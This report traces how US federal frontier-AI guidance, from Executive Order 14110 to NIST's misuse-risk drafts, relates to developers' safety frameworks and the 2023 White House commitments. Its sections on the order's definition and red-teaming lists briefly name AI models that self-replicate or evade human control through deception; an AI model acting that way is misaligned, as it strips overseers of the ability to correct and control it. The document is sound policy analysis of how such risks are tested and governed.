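# United States federal guidance on frontier AI and what it took from developers' safety policies, 2023 to 2026

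## Developer safety policies and federal instruments: the background

Between 2023 and January 2025, the United States government wrote its first rules and guidance for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency in the Department of Commerce, then published two drafts of guidance on how developers should keep people from misusing such models. NIST's new testing unit, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), signed agreements with the developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the same period, those companies and their rivals were writing safety policies and making public promises, and the federal documents share much of the vocabulary and many of the practices in them. Did the federal government copy the companies, and did what it copied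 last after President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025?

The overlap between federal guidance and developers' safety policies is weaker evidence of copying than it appears. The White House sought and published the companies' first joint promises, Anthropic reused some of that language in its own policy, and a fairly small circle of researchers advised both companies and governments.

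### Promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. (AGORA, a database of AI policy texts, has a copy of that day's fact sheet under the title *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).) The companies accepted eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to red-team their models (test them by deliberately trying to make them fail or cause harm) with help from independent experts. They also promised to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments, guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who holds them run it), reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish the abilities and limits of each major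 new model. The other three commitments covered marking AI-generated audio and images, research on bias and privacy, and using AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

The red-teaming commitment matters most for federal guidance. The companies agreed to check whether a model could make it easier to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help attackers find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself, and what it could do with access to tools and physical systems. Many AI companies already did red-teaming before the July 2023 commitments, as lawyers noted that week in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023).

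The commitments had two large gaps. Those that concerned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they did not cover the products people were using. And although the White House wrote in its preamble that companies have a duty to make products safe before release, none of the eight commitments named a test result that would stop a release. The companies promised to look for dangers and report on them without saying what they would do if they found any.

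A second group signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the same eight headings with small changes. It covers any model more powerful than the signatory's own current best, presumably because few of these firms would ever train a model more powerful than GPT-4. Signatories are to test for the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". By August 2024 there were 16 signatories in total.

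The administration was open about its plan to build on these commitments, so any resemblance between them and the later executive order is unsurprising. In July it called them only a first step towards binding obligations. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as a bridge to government action and confirmed that an executive order was on the way. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered substantially the same ground.

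### How a developer safety framework works

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first developer safety framework, meaning a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became the independent organisation METR. In the policy, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano, and also named "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US as an influence.

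The method has five steps, and the later frameworks follow it with variations.

Anthropic began by limiting the policy to catastrophes, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It saw two ways this could happen. People could misuse a model, above all for weapons or cyberattacks, or a model could act and copy itself without human control.

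Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. A chess program is at level 1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2 because such models could sometimes give weapons-related information that a search engine would not, though too unreliably to be of practical use. A model reaches level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeds at half of a set list of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. These are capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, whereas compute thresholds depend on the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

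The misuse half of level 3 depends on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what a person could already do with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic deliberately left other companies' language models out of this baseline. If every developer could point to a rival's equally dangerous model, no model would ever count as adding risk, and Anthropic wanted to avoid that "race to the bottom".

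Anthropic promised to run its evaluations after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, the amount of computing a model would have needed if training methods had not improved) and also every three months. It aimed to have the tests give a warning at about one sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin. If a model fell just short of triggering a warning, its effective compute could grow at most fourfold before the next test, leaving it a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. Anthropic also chose to judge a model's underlying ability and ignore its trained refusals, because it reasoned that a thief could remove those with further training for under 1% of the original cost.

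The fourth step ties protective measures to the result. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic committed to security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that a state could do so only at significant expense. Before releasing one, it committed to let world-class experts attack the model with its safeguards switched on, for "at least many dozens of hours" per topic, and to release it only if they failed to get seriously dangerous help. (Safeguards are the measures that stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities: refusals, filters, limits on access.)

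The White House commitments lacked the last step, in which Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures lagged behind its models. If a model turned out to have passed the next level during training, the company would immediately lock down the weights and its leadership would consider deleting them.

The value of Anthropic's policy is debatable. The company ran the tests itself and could decide that a test its model had tripped was too cautious. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to threaten disaster, and it had not yet defined level 4. Still, outsiders could now check Anthropic's conduct against a written rule, which no other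 major developer offered in September 2023.

### From the UK summit to Seoul

Before the UK government held the first AI Safety Summit at the start of November 2023, its Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading developers to set out their safety policies in nine areas. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published theirs on 27 October, according to LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023). One area, "responsible capability scaling", was close in name and substance to Anthropic's September policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for the idea and pointed to that existing policy.

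On the same day, British officials published their own list of 42 good practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, compiled with help from research institutes, academics, companies and civil society. In *Leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues found that the six companies fell short of it. So by the end of October, American officials could read a detailed government text on frontier safety that was stricter than what the companies were doing.

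Biden signed Executive Order 14110 three days later. On 2 November, governments and developers at the summit agreed that governments should test the next generation of models before release, in part through partnerships with AI safety institutes, according to the chair's statement from the UK Government (2023). The American testing agreements of 2024 may have come from this agreement rather than from developers' safety policies.

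OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, seven weeks after the order, credits both the July commitments and other organisations' responsible scaling policies. OpenAI graded models from low to critical in four categories of danger: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. For biological and similar weapons, "medium" meant that the model gave existing experts meaningfully better help, and "high" that it let someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a threat. OpenAI scored every model with and without safeguards. It would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards on, and would continue developing only those that scored high or lower. OpenAI (2025) still gave the same limit on development in a February update on its voluntary commitments.

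OpenAI's policy differed from Anthropic's. OpenAI promised to run tests at every doubling of effective compute, while Anthropic had promised them at every fourfold increase. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. Its chief executive or a delegate made the decisions, and the board could reverse them. The internal Safety Advisory Group could make recommendations but could not block decisions.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, and the company aimed to have the framework fully in place by early 2025. On 21 May, around a second summit, held in Seoul, 16 companies, including Samsung, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with the British and South Korean governments. Each promised to publish a similar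 framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, to state at what point a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. Anthropic had acted alone when it published its framework in September 2023, but companies from several countries had now promised to do the same.

Dates set the outer limits of what any federal text could have copied.

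| Date | Document | In print when Biden signed the order? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Voluntary commitments, first seven companies | Yes |
| 12 September 2023 | Voluntary commitments, eight more companies | Yes |
| 19 September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic | Yes |
| 27 October 2023 | Six companies' policies for the UK summit | Yes, by three days |
| 18 December 2023 | Preparedness Framework (Beta), OpenAI | No |
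| 17 May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind | No |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | No |

NIST had access to all seven frameworks when it released its first draft guidance in July 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten theirs since then.

### What force the federal instruments have

An executive order is a written instruction from the president that executive agencies must follow. It binds private companies only where the president has authority from the Constitution or Congress. The Supreme Court blocked Harry Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills by executive order because he had authority from neither. For the reporting duties that Executive Order 14110 placed on AI developers, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Any later president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but revocation does not by itself undo what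 agencies have done in the meantime. Published guidelines stay published until the agency withdraws them, and signed agreements stay in place until someone ends them.

NIST guidance is not binding on companies. NIST writes standards and measurement methods, and it cannot fine a developer for ignoring them. When it announced the second draft of its guidelines, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency described the contents as "voluntary best practices". Biden's order required the Secretary of Commerce to produce such guidelines but did not require developers to follow them. Guidance of this sort gains force indirectly, when a procurement contract or a state law refers to it, or when a court considers what a careful company would have done. If NIST copies a practice from one developer, that developer is not disadvantaged, but a competitor without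 the practice may have to explain why it lacks it.

The testing agreements that AISI announced in August 2024 were memorandums of understanding, which set out how two parties intend to work together, usually without creating duties that either could enforce in court. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that AISI would receive major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after public release. In practice, the agreements go much further than the 2023 commitments because they give government staff access to the models. They may be no more legally binding, and if a company lost interest, the arrangement would probably end.

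The voluntary commitments carried one small legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and breaking a public promise might count as deception. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought this sort of arrangement was valuable only as a beginning. He wrote in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that it "must lead towards future binding regulations".

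### How to tell a borrowing from a common source

A borrowing here means a term or practice in a federal document that developers' policies or public promises used first, with some evidence of a link between the two. Resemblance alone is not enough. Three checks are the main way to tell whether a link exists.

Publication dates can sometimes show that a federal document did not borrow from a developer's policy. The executive order of October 2023, for example, cannot have taken anything from OpenAI's framework of December 2023. Dates are weaker evidence that borrowing did occur, because companies and officials talk before they publish. The July 2023 commitments are hard to classify because the companies made the promises, but the White House issued the text and consulted 20 other governments in preparing it, and the public record does not show who proposed which phrase. This report counts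 them as the companies' own. Some ideas clearly passed from the government to the companies, which cited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in the commitments as an example of the shared standards they would adopt.

A citation is the best available evidence that a federal text drew on a company's safety policy, and NIST cited several developers' policies in its first draft. Executive orders have no footnotes, so the lack of a citation in one proves nothing, and the comparison has to rely on wording. In July 2023 the companies promised to test how systems could "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". Three months later, the executive order defined a dual-use foundation model, its term for a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. The definition includes the phrase "lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts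 to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" such weapons. The similarity looks like more than chance, but both texts came from the same White House, and officials may have been reusing their own drafting as much as a company's.

Two papers from 2023 make it possible that developers and the federal government drew on the same research for nearly everything in the frameworks. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, argued that developers should test models for dangerous abilities, such as cyberattack, deception and help with weapons, and should let the results govern decisions on training, release and security. It described most of Anthropic's method four months before Anthropic published it. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed that governments set safety standards for frontier models, require developers to report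 to regulators, and perhaps license them. It gave training runs above 10^26 operations as an example of a possible threshold.

Staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI co-wrote both papers, and Anthropic's Jack Clark co-wrote the first, but neither paper is a company policy. A federal official who had read only these two papers could have arrived at much of what the companies later published.

The protection of model weights shows how the checks can conflict. The first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) advised developers to guard against insiders by limiting access to weights within the organisation. Anthropic had committed to the same measure in September 2023, which suggests borrowing, but it had taken its sentence almost word for word from the July commitments, and said so. NIST cited no company at this point in the draft. For the risk of theft, it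 cited *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic had developed its security measures in consultation with people writing a RAND report on the same subject, almost certainly the same one. Restricting access to valuable secrets is also ordinary security practice that long predates AI companies. The evidence best supports a common source, with the July commitments as a possible channel.

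People can also carry ideas into federal guidance. Christiano helped shape the responsible scaling idea, advised Anthropic on its tests and co-wrote the Shevlane paper. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at AISI, three months before it issued that first draft. Where a federal document from those months matches a developer framework and has no citation, he is as plausible a link as the company's published policy. Any idea that came through him would have been an outside researcher's, which Anthropic had been the first to adopt.

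## Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duties, October 2023 to September 2024

Executive Order 14110 ran to more than 100 pages. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation of new technology, counted 136 deliverables in it, according to his testimony in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Many had nothing to do with frontier models, because Biden also wanted agencies to work on privacy, jobs, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. The duties on companies that train the most capable models are in section 4.2, and all of them are reporting duties. The order set no test that companies had to pass and gave no official the power to stop a release.

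### Which models counted

Section 4.2 applies to dual-use foundation models, and section 3(k) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) sets five conditions for being one. The developer trained the model on broad data. The training generally relied on self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data without people labelling examples. The model has at least tens of billions of parameters, and it is useful across a wide range of contexts. Lastly, it performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so. The definition gives three examples of such a risk:

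- the model makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- it enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets;
- it can evade human control or oversight through deception or by hiding what it is doing.

The words "such as" come before the list, so a model that was dangerous in some other way could also qualify.

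Most large language models of 2023 met the first four conditions, so whether the definition covered a model depended almost entirely on the last, a loose capability threshold. Anthropic had tied its level 3 partly to success on half of a set list of tasks, but the order's drafters did not specify how high a "high level of performance" had to be or who would measure it. It would therefore have been hard to say in October 2023 whether GPT-4 was a dual-use foundation model.

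The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covers a model even if its developer releases it with safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had made the same choice a month earlier. The close agreement between the two texts is weak evidence of copying, because anyone worried about stolen or modified models would probably have arrived at the same rule. The term did not come from the companies, whose July 2023 commitments do not contain it. "Dual-use" is a word from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau that later ran the reporting scheme, also administers export controls.

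### What developers had to report

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duties. They applied to any company developing a potential dual-use foundation model or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one, so a company could have to report before it had trained anything. Companies were to keep reporting for as long as the work continued.

A company first had to describe its current and planned training, including the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the process from sophisticated threats. The drafters presumably asked about the process as well as the finished model because an intruder who tampered with training data might plant a flaw in the model.

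The company also had to report who owned the model's weights, who held them, and how it protected them. The order set no minimum standard of protection, so a company with poor security could comply by describing it.

The company then had to report the results of red-team tests based on NIST guidance and describe what it had done in response, such as adding mitigations. Section 4.1(a)(ii) gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write that guidance. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: help for non-state actors with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons therefore had no such results to report and was not in breach.

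This link between the two sections gave NIST's guidance a little force. Developers did not have to follow it, but any that did would have to send the government their results.

Section 4.2 also required any company, individual or organisation that acquired, built or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. A separate part of the section, which relied on emergency economic powers against foreign cyberattackers, required Commerce to propose rules for American cloud providers. Under these rules, providers would have to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The July commitments included nothing similar to these cloud rules.

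Executive Order 14110 left out the core of Anthropic's policy, which was to pause after a dangerous test result. Under section 4.2, a company that found its model was excellent at designing pathogens had to report the finding but could then release the model.

### The thresholds, and how far away they were

Biden told Commerce to define the technical conditions that would bring a model or cluster under these duties. Until it did so, interim numbers applied:

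- for models in general, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training (single arithmetic steps on whole numbers or on decimals);
- for models that learned mainly from biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations;
- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, in machines that shared one data centre and had network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

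While the interim thresholds applied, companies had to report based on computing power, even though the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what a model can do.

The two main numbers fit together. Suppose a company owns a cluster exactly at the threshold and runs it flat out. The time it needs to reach the model threshold is the number of operations divided by the speed:

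10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds

A million seconds is about 11.6 days. No real cluster reaches its theoretical maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At an illustrative average of 35% of the maximum, the run would last about 33 days. At full speed, the same cluster would pass the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or under 17 minutes.

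A cluster at the reporting threshold was enormous for 2023. Nvidia's H100, then the leading training chip, does roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training, so reaching the threshold would take about 100,000 of them. A cluster with a fifth of that speed could still produce a reportable model in about 58 days at full speed. The developer would then have to report the model, but nobody would have to report the cluster.

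GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained at the scale of 10^25 operations, according to *Data on AI Models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The order's general threshold of 10^26 was well above that. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. By September 2025 analysts thought that several recent models had passed the threshold, and Grok 4 had the highest compute estimate, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025).

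On these estimates, no model released while the order was in force had crossed the general threshold. The duty may still have applied to some developers, because they often keep their training compute secret and Epoch AI can count a model only once the public knows about it, which may be some time after training. xAI almost certainly did much of Grok-3's training before January 2025. Because companies also had to report planned training, runs of this size could have been reportable throughout 2024.

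Epoch AI's central projection is around 30 notable models above the order's 10^26 threshold by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and over 200 by the start of 2030. Had the reporting requirement stayed in force, Commerce would have had to keep raising the threshold or accept a long list of reporting companies. The European Union's AI Act set a threshold of 10^25, and Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above that level by June 2025.

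### Where the duties came from

The list of red-teaming subjects is the clearest borrowing in the order, following the July 2023 commitments subject by subject and in the same sequence.

| Danger | July 2023 commitments | Definition in the order | Interim red-teaming list in section 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical, radiological | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Biological only |
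| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use of tools | Yes, including control of physical systems | No | Yes |
| Self-replication | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evading human control by deception | No | Yes | No |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | No |

In July 2023 the companies had promised to publish their safety tests, apart from dangerous details. Under the order they would instead report to Commerce, and the results would stay confidential. The order's red-teaming requirements matched fairly closely the binding obligations the White House had foreshadowed in July, perhaps because it reused its own text.

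The executive order and Anthropic's policy probably both took their concern about self-replication from elsewhere. ARC Evals specialised in testing whether models could act on their own, and Anthropic drew on its expertise for those tests. The White House cannot have taken the idea from Anthropic's policy, because the companies had promised in July 2023, two months before the policy came out, to look for self-replication.

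The definition's third example, evasion of human control by deception, does not appear in the July commitments. It does match the Shevlane paper of May 2023, which lists deception among the abilities to test for. A common research source is a better explanation for this example than copying from companies.

The duty on model weights partly matched the companies' earlier promise to guard unreleased weights. The order required them to describe their protective measures to the government. It also required them to report who owned and possessed the weights and how they protected the integrity of training, which the promise had not covered.

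The companies had not promised to tell the government before they trained a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al.) had proposed something similar, calling for reports to regulators. On 20 July 2023, the day before the companies came to the White House, CNAS's *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* gave the administration recommendations on testing frontier models around their release and on the role of regulators.

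RAND was more directly involved in the order. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, that Matheny had acknowledged helping the White House with it (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz also cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had worked on section 4 in particular. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress. That official was Jeff Alstott, whose testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), was given on 19 September 2023, the day Anthropic published its policy.

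Cruz's letter is hostile to the administration, which it accuses of planning to censor Americans through AI rules, and its account of the drafting relies on a news report. But RAND acknowledged making recommendations, and no comparable evidence links any company's safety policy to section 4. The two possible sources were not fully separate, because Matheny was also one of the five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Ideas could have moved between RAND and Anthropic in either direction.

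The order differs most from developer safety frameworks in its compute threshold. Anthropic (2023) also used compute, but to schedule tests, with one round for every fourfold increase in effective compute.

If a developer scaled up from a training run of 10^25 operations to the order's threshold of 10^26 without changing its training methods, Anthropic's rule would require a test at 4 × 10^25, well before the developer had to report to the government, and another at 1.6 × 10^26. OpenAI's later promise to test at every doubling would mean three rounds before the threshold, at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25. If better methods then made each operation twice as productive, a run of 5 × 10^25 would produce about as capable a model as an older run of 10^26. Effective compute counts that gain but the order's threshold does not, so the capability at which reporting began would have risen every year that Commerce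 left the threshold unchanged.

The 10^26 threshold may well have come from outside company policy, since the Anderljung paper had used that number of operations as its example three months before the order. The exemption for existing products is more likely to have come from the July commitments, which applied only to models more powerful than any yet released. The 10^26 threshold also excluded released models. The commitments included nothing like the order's lower threshold for biological models.

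### How the Commerce Department used the power

A week after the signing, Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) expected the duties to fall on companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Commerce first used the power on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, by sending a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Its proposed rule that September described the survey but did not name the recipients (Federal Register, 2024).

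That BIS rule would have replaced the one-off survey with permanent reporting. Any American person or organisation, and anyone located in the United States, would have had to email the bureau each quarter if they were carrying out a qualifying activity or planned to within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for instance, would have covered plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete reply and 7 days for any follow-up. A company that had reported once and then had nothing further to report would have had to confirm this each quarter for the next seven quarters.

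BIS mostly kept the order's definitions and thresholds, but it changed some details that affect who would report:

- It proposed to raise the network speed in the cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre.
- It specified how to count, so that a multiplication followed by an addition is two operations, and a cluster's speed excludes the gains from "sparsity", a technique for skipping some of the calculations.
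- It left the 10^23 threshold for biological models to a separate survey.

BIS's proposed rule also widened what companies would have to disclose. The order called for results from red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, which NIST had so far issued only in draft. The proposed rule covers results from "relevant" red-teaming and does not mention NIST, so a developer could not have withheld results just because it used its own methods. BIS also added a fourth subject to its questions, any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. BIS attributes that subject to section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, but the section lists only three.

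BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, and that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. That is about 330 hours each if there were 15. BIS acknowledged that the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". It invited comments until 11 October.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. In the usual account, repeated in an opinion piece in The Hill, presidents had used it to give government orders priority, or to offer loans and purchase commitments to manufacturers who would make more of what the military needed. Biden instead used it to collect safety test results from software developers.

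Commerce relied on section 705 of the Act, which lets the president obtain information from anyone, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", where this is necessary or appropriate to administering the Act. This power explicitly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence, which the Act defines to include homeland security. BIS argued in the Federal Register that such studies should include AI because manufacturers of military aircraft, missile launchers and intelligence equipment already used AI models, and more general models would improve their products. It said the government therefore needed to know how many companies could build these models, in case it had to encourage more production, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough to put into weapons. BIS also said the government had to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might use such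 models.

Critics said that requiring these reports under the Defense Production Act reversed the law's purpose. Twenty state attorneys general wrote to Commerce in February 2024 that the Act is for promoting production and does not let the government regulate a new technology. At the House Oversight Committee hearing in March, Chilson argued that American industry faced no threat to its supply of AI and that the White House, if anything, feared there would be too much of it. He added that reporting would not increase production and that the Act could not be used to bypass Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills at the time.

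The first two points are weaker than they sound, because the government can gather information for a study without an existing shortage. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) routinely surveys industries about their workforce, supply chains and finances under the same section. The critics had a stronger argument about purpose. When BIS announced the rule, it said the reports would be vital for ensuring that AI met strict standards of safety and reliability and carried a limited risk of misuse. That is regulatory language, and it fits the order much better than the passages about missile launchers do. Whether a model helps amateurs make a pathogen matters a great deal to the public but reveals little about whether American industry can supply the armed forces. The legal case looks reasonable for a single survey, but weaker for permanent quarterly reports about dangerous abilities.

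Other objections concerned emergencies. Senator Mike Rounds said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) that "there's not a national emergency" on AI. Nancy Mace, who chaired the March hearing, argued that if AI was an emergency it was a permanent one, so the new powers had no natural end. The passages of Section 705 that Commerce relied on do not mention an emergency, which weakens this objection. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports a different complaint from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee. She called Biden inconsistent for using the Act on AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor plants.

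Some critics misdescribed the order. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the hearing that developers would have to submit to government-run red-teaming. Section 4.2 required them only to report test results.

Biden's defenders at the hearing mostly avoided the legal question. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the panel, said that the sitting Congress had passed only 31 laws, half of them to name post offices, and that the president had a duty to act when Congress would not. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution also said that Biden had invoked the Defense Production Act because Congress had done nothing. Congress's inaction explains why Biden used the Act, but it does not change what the Act allows. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo did little better when Representative Jay Obernolte questioned her in June. She cited other uses of the Act,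 such as for semiconductors, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), an account from an opponent of the rule.

Some critics feared that the data could be stolen from the government. Hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account in 2023, and Mace asked whether Commerce could keep companies' most valuable secrets from China. She quoted John Villasenor of Brookings, who called a list of the country's AI clusters a "target list" for foreign spies and saboteurs. Commerce answered that the Act already made the reports confidential, which protects companies from publication but not from theft.

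In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, questioned the use of computing thresholds. The objection would have applied even if Congress had written the reporting rule into law.

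## The first NIST draft on misuse risk, July 2024

On 26 July 2024, the deadline set by the same order, NIST released a 27-page draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) for public comment. The draft asked developers to work out what each model could do, who might misuse it and how much of that risk they were willing to accept. It set no compute threshold. NIST acknowledged that more computing, data or parameters can improve a model, but considered the link between those quantities and any given risk uncertain.

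On the same day, NIST released free software for testing AI systems against attacks and the final version of its Generative AI Profile, a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Conrad Stosz, AISI's director of policy, said in a webinar the following week that the misuse guidelines had "a lot of room for improvements". AISI planned to publish a final version later that year, but NIST instead issued a second draft after more than 70 experts commented on the first.

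### How the draft works

The draft sets seven objectives, such as managing the risk of model theft, and 21 practices for meeting them. Each practice comes with recommendations on how to carry it out. Nearly every practice also has a list of documents that a company could share, publicly or with chosen recipients, to show what it had done. A company may use a different practice if it documents the alternative just as fully and explains why it works at least as well. But no agency collects these documents, so a company that ignores the draft doesn't have to explain why.

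The draft defines misuse as deliberately using a model to cause harm. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, deception, child sexual abuse images, and intimate images of real people made without their consent. NIST left bias, discrimination and invented facts to its other guidance. In an endnote, it also excluded accidents and acknowledged that smaller specialised models, including some image generators, can cause harm. Because the draft covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, it probably leaves out some of the software used to make sexual images of real people.

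The recommendations are mainly for the company that first trains a model, because that company has the most control over the model's abilities, its safeguards and who gets access. A cloud provider that leads the release takes on some of the responsibility.

NIST acknowledged that the available measurements are poor. A model that looks dangerous in a simple test may prove harmless in a realistic one. An attack may depend on equipment or a means of delivery that no model can supply. Developers have few good ways to check whether safeguards work in real conditions, and they may not employ anyone who knows enough about weapons to judge a model's answers. Attackers may also spend longer on a model than its testers do. NIST listed seven problems of this kind, which presumably explains why so many of its recommendations begin with "consider".

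### From a threat profile to a threshold

In Practice 1.1, NIST recommends that a developer keep a list of threat profiles. Each profile combines an ability of the model, a person or group who might misuse it, and the harmful task they might accomplish. For example, a developer planning a new language model might write a profile for someone with no training in biology who wants to make a biological weapon and hopes the model will explain what textbooks leave unclear. A trained microbiologist with the same aim would need a separate profile, because the model would help that person in different ways. NIST suggests showing the list to outside experts, and perhaps letting them explore a model freely, to find threats the developer may have missed.

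The developer then estimates how much harm a successful attack would do, how many novices might try, and how much the model would help them compared with what they could already use, including other AI models. This last estimate is the profile's marginal risk. NIST also advises developers to consider whether something outside the model would prevent the harm anyway. If suppliers screened customers so well that no novice could buy the necessary materials, better advice from a model would change little.

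Practice 1.3 covers the period before training. The developer finds existing models whose dangerous abilities have already been measured, compares them with the planned model, estimates how the new one will perform, and judges how uncertain that estimate is. Suppose the company's last model gave novices no measurable advantage over a search engine. That result is a fair guide to a slightly larger model, but a poor guide to one trained with ten times as much computing and a new method. In the second case, NIST suggests measuring the ability at intervals during development so that less depends on the forecast. The draft's list of documents includes both the forecast and the later measurements, so readers could check how accurate the forecast was.

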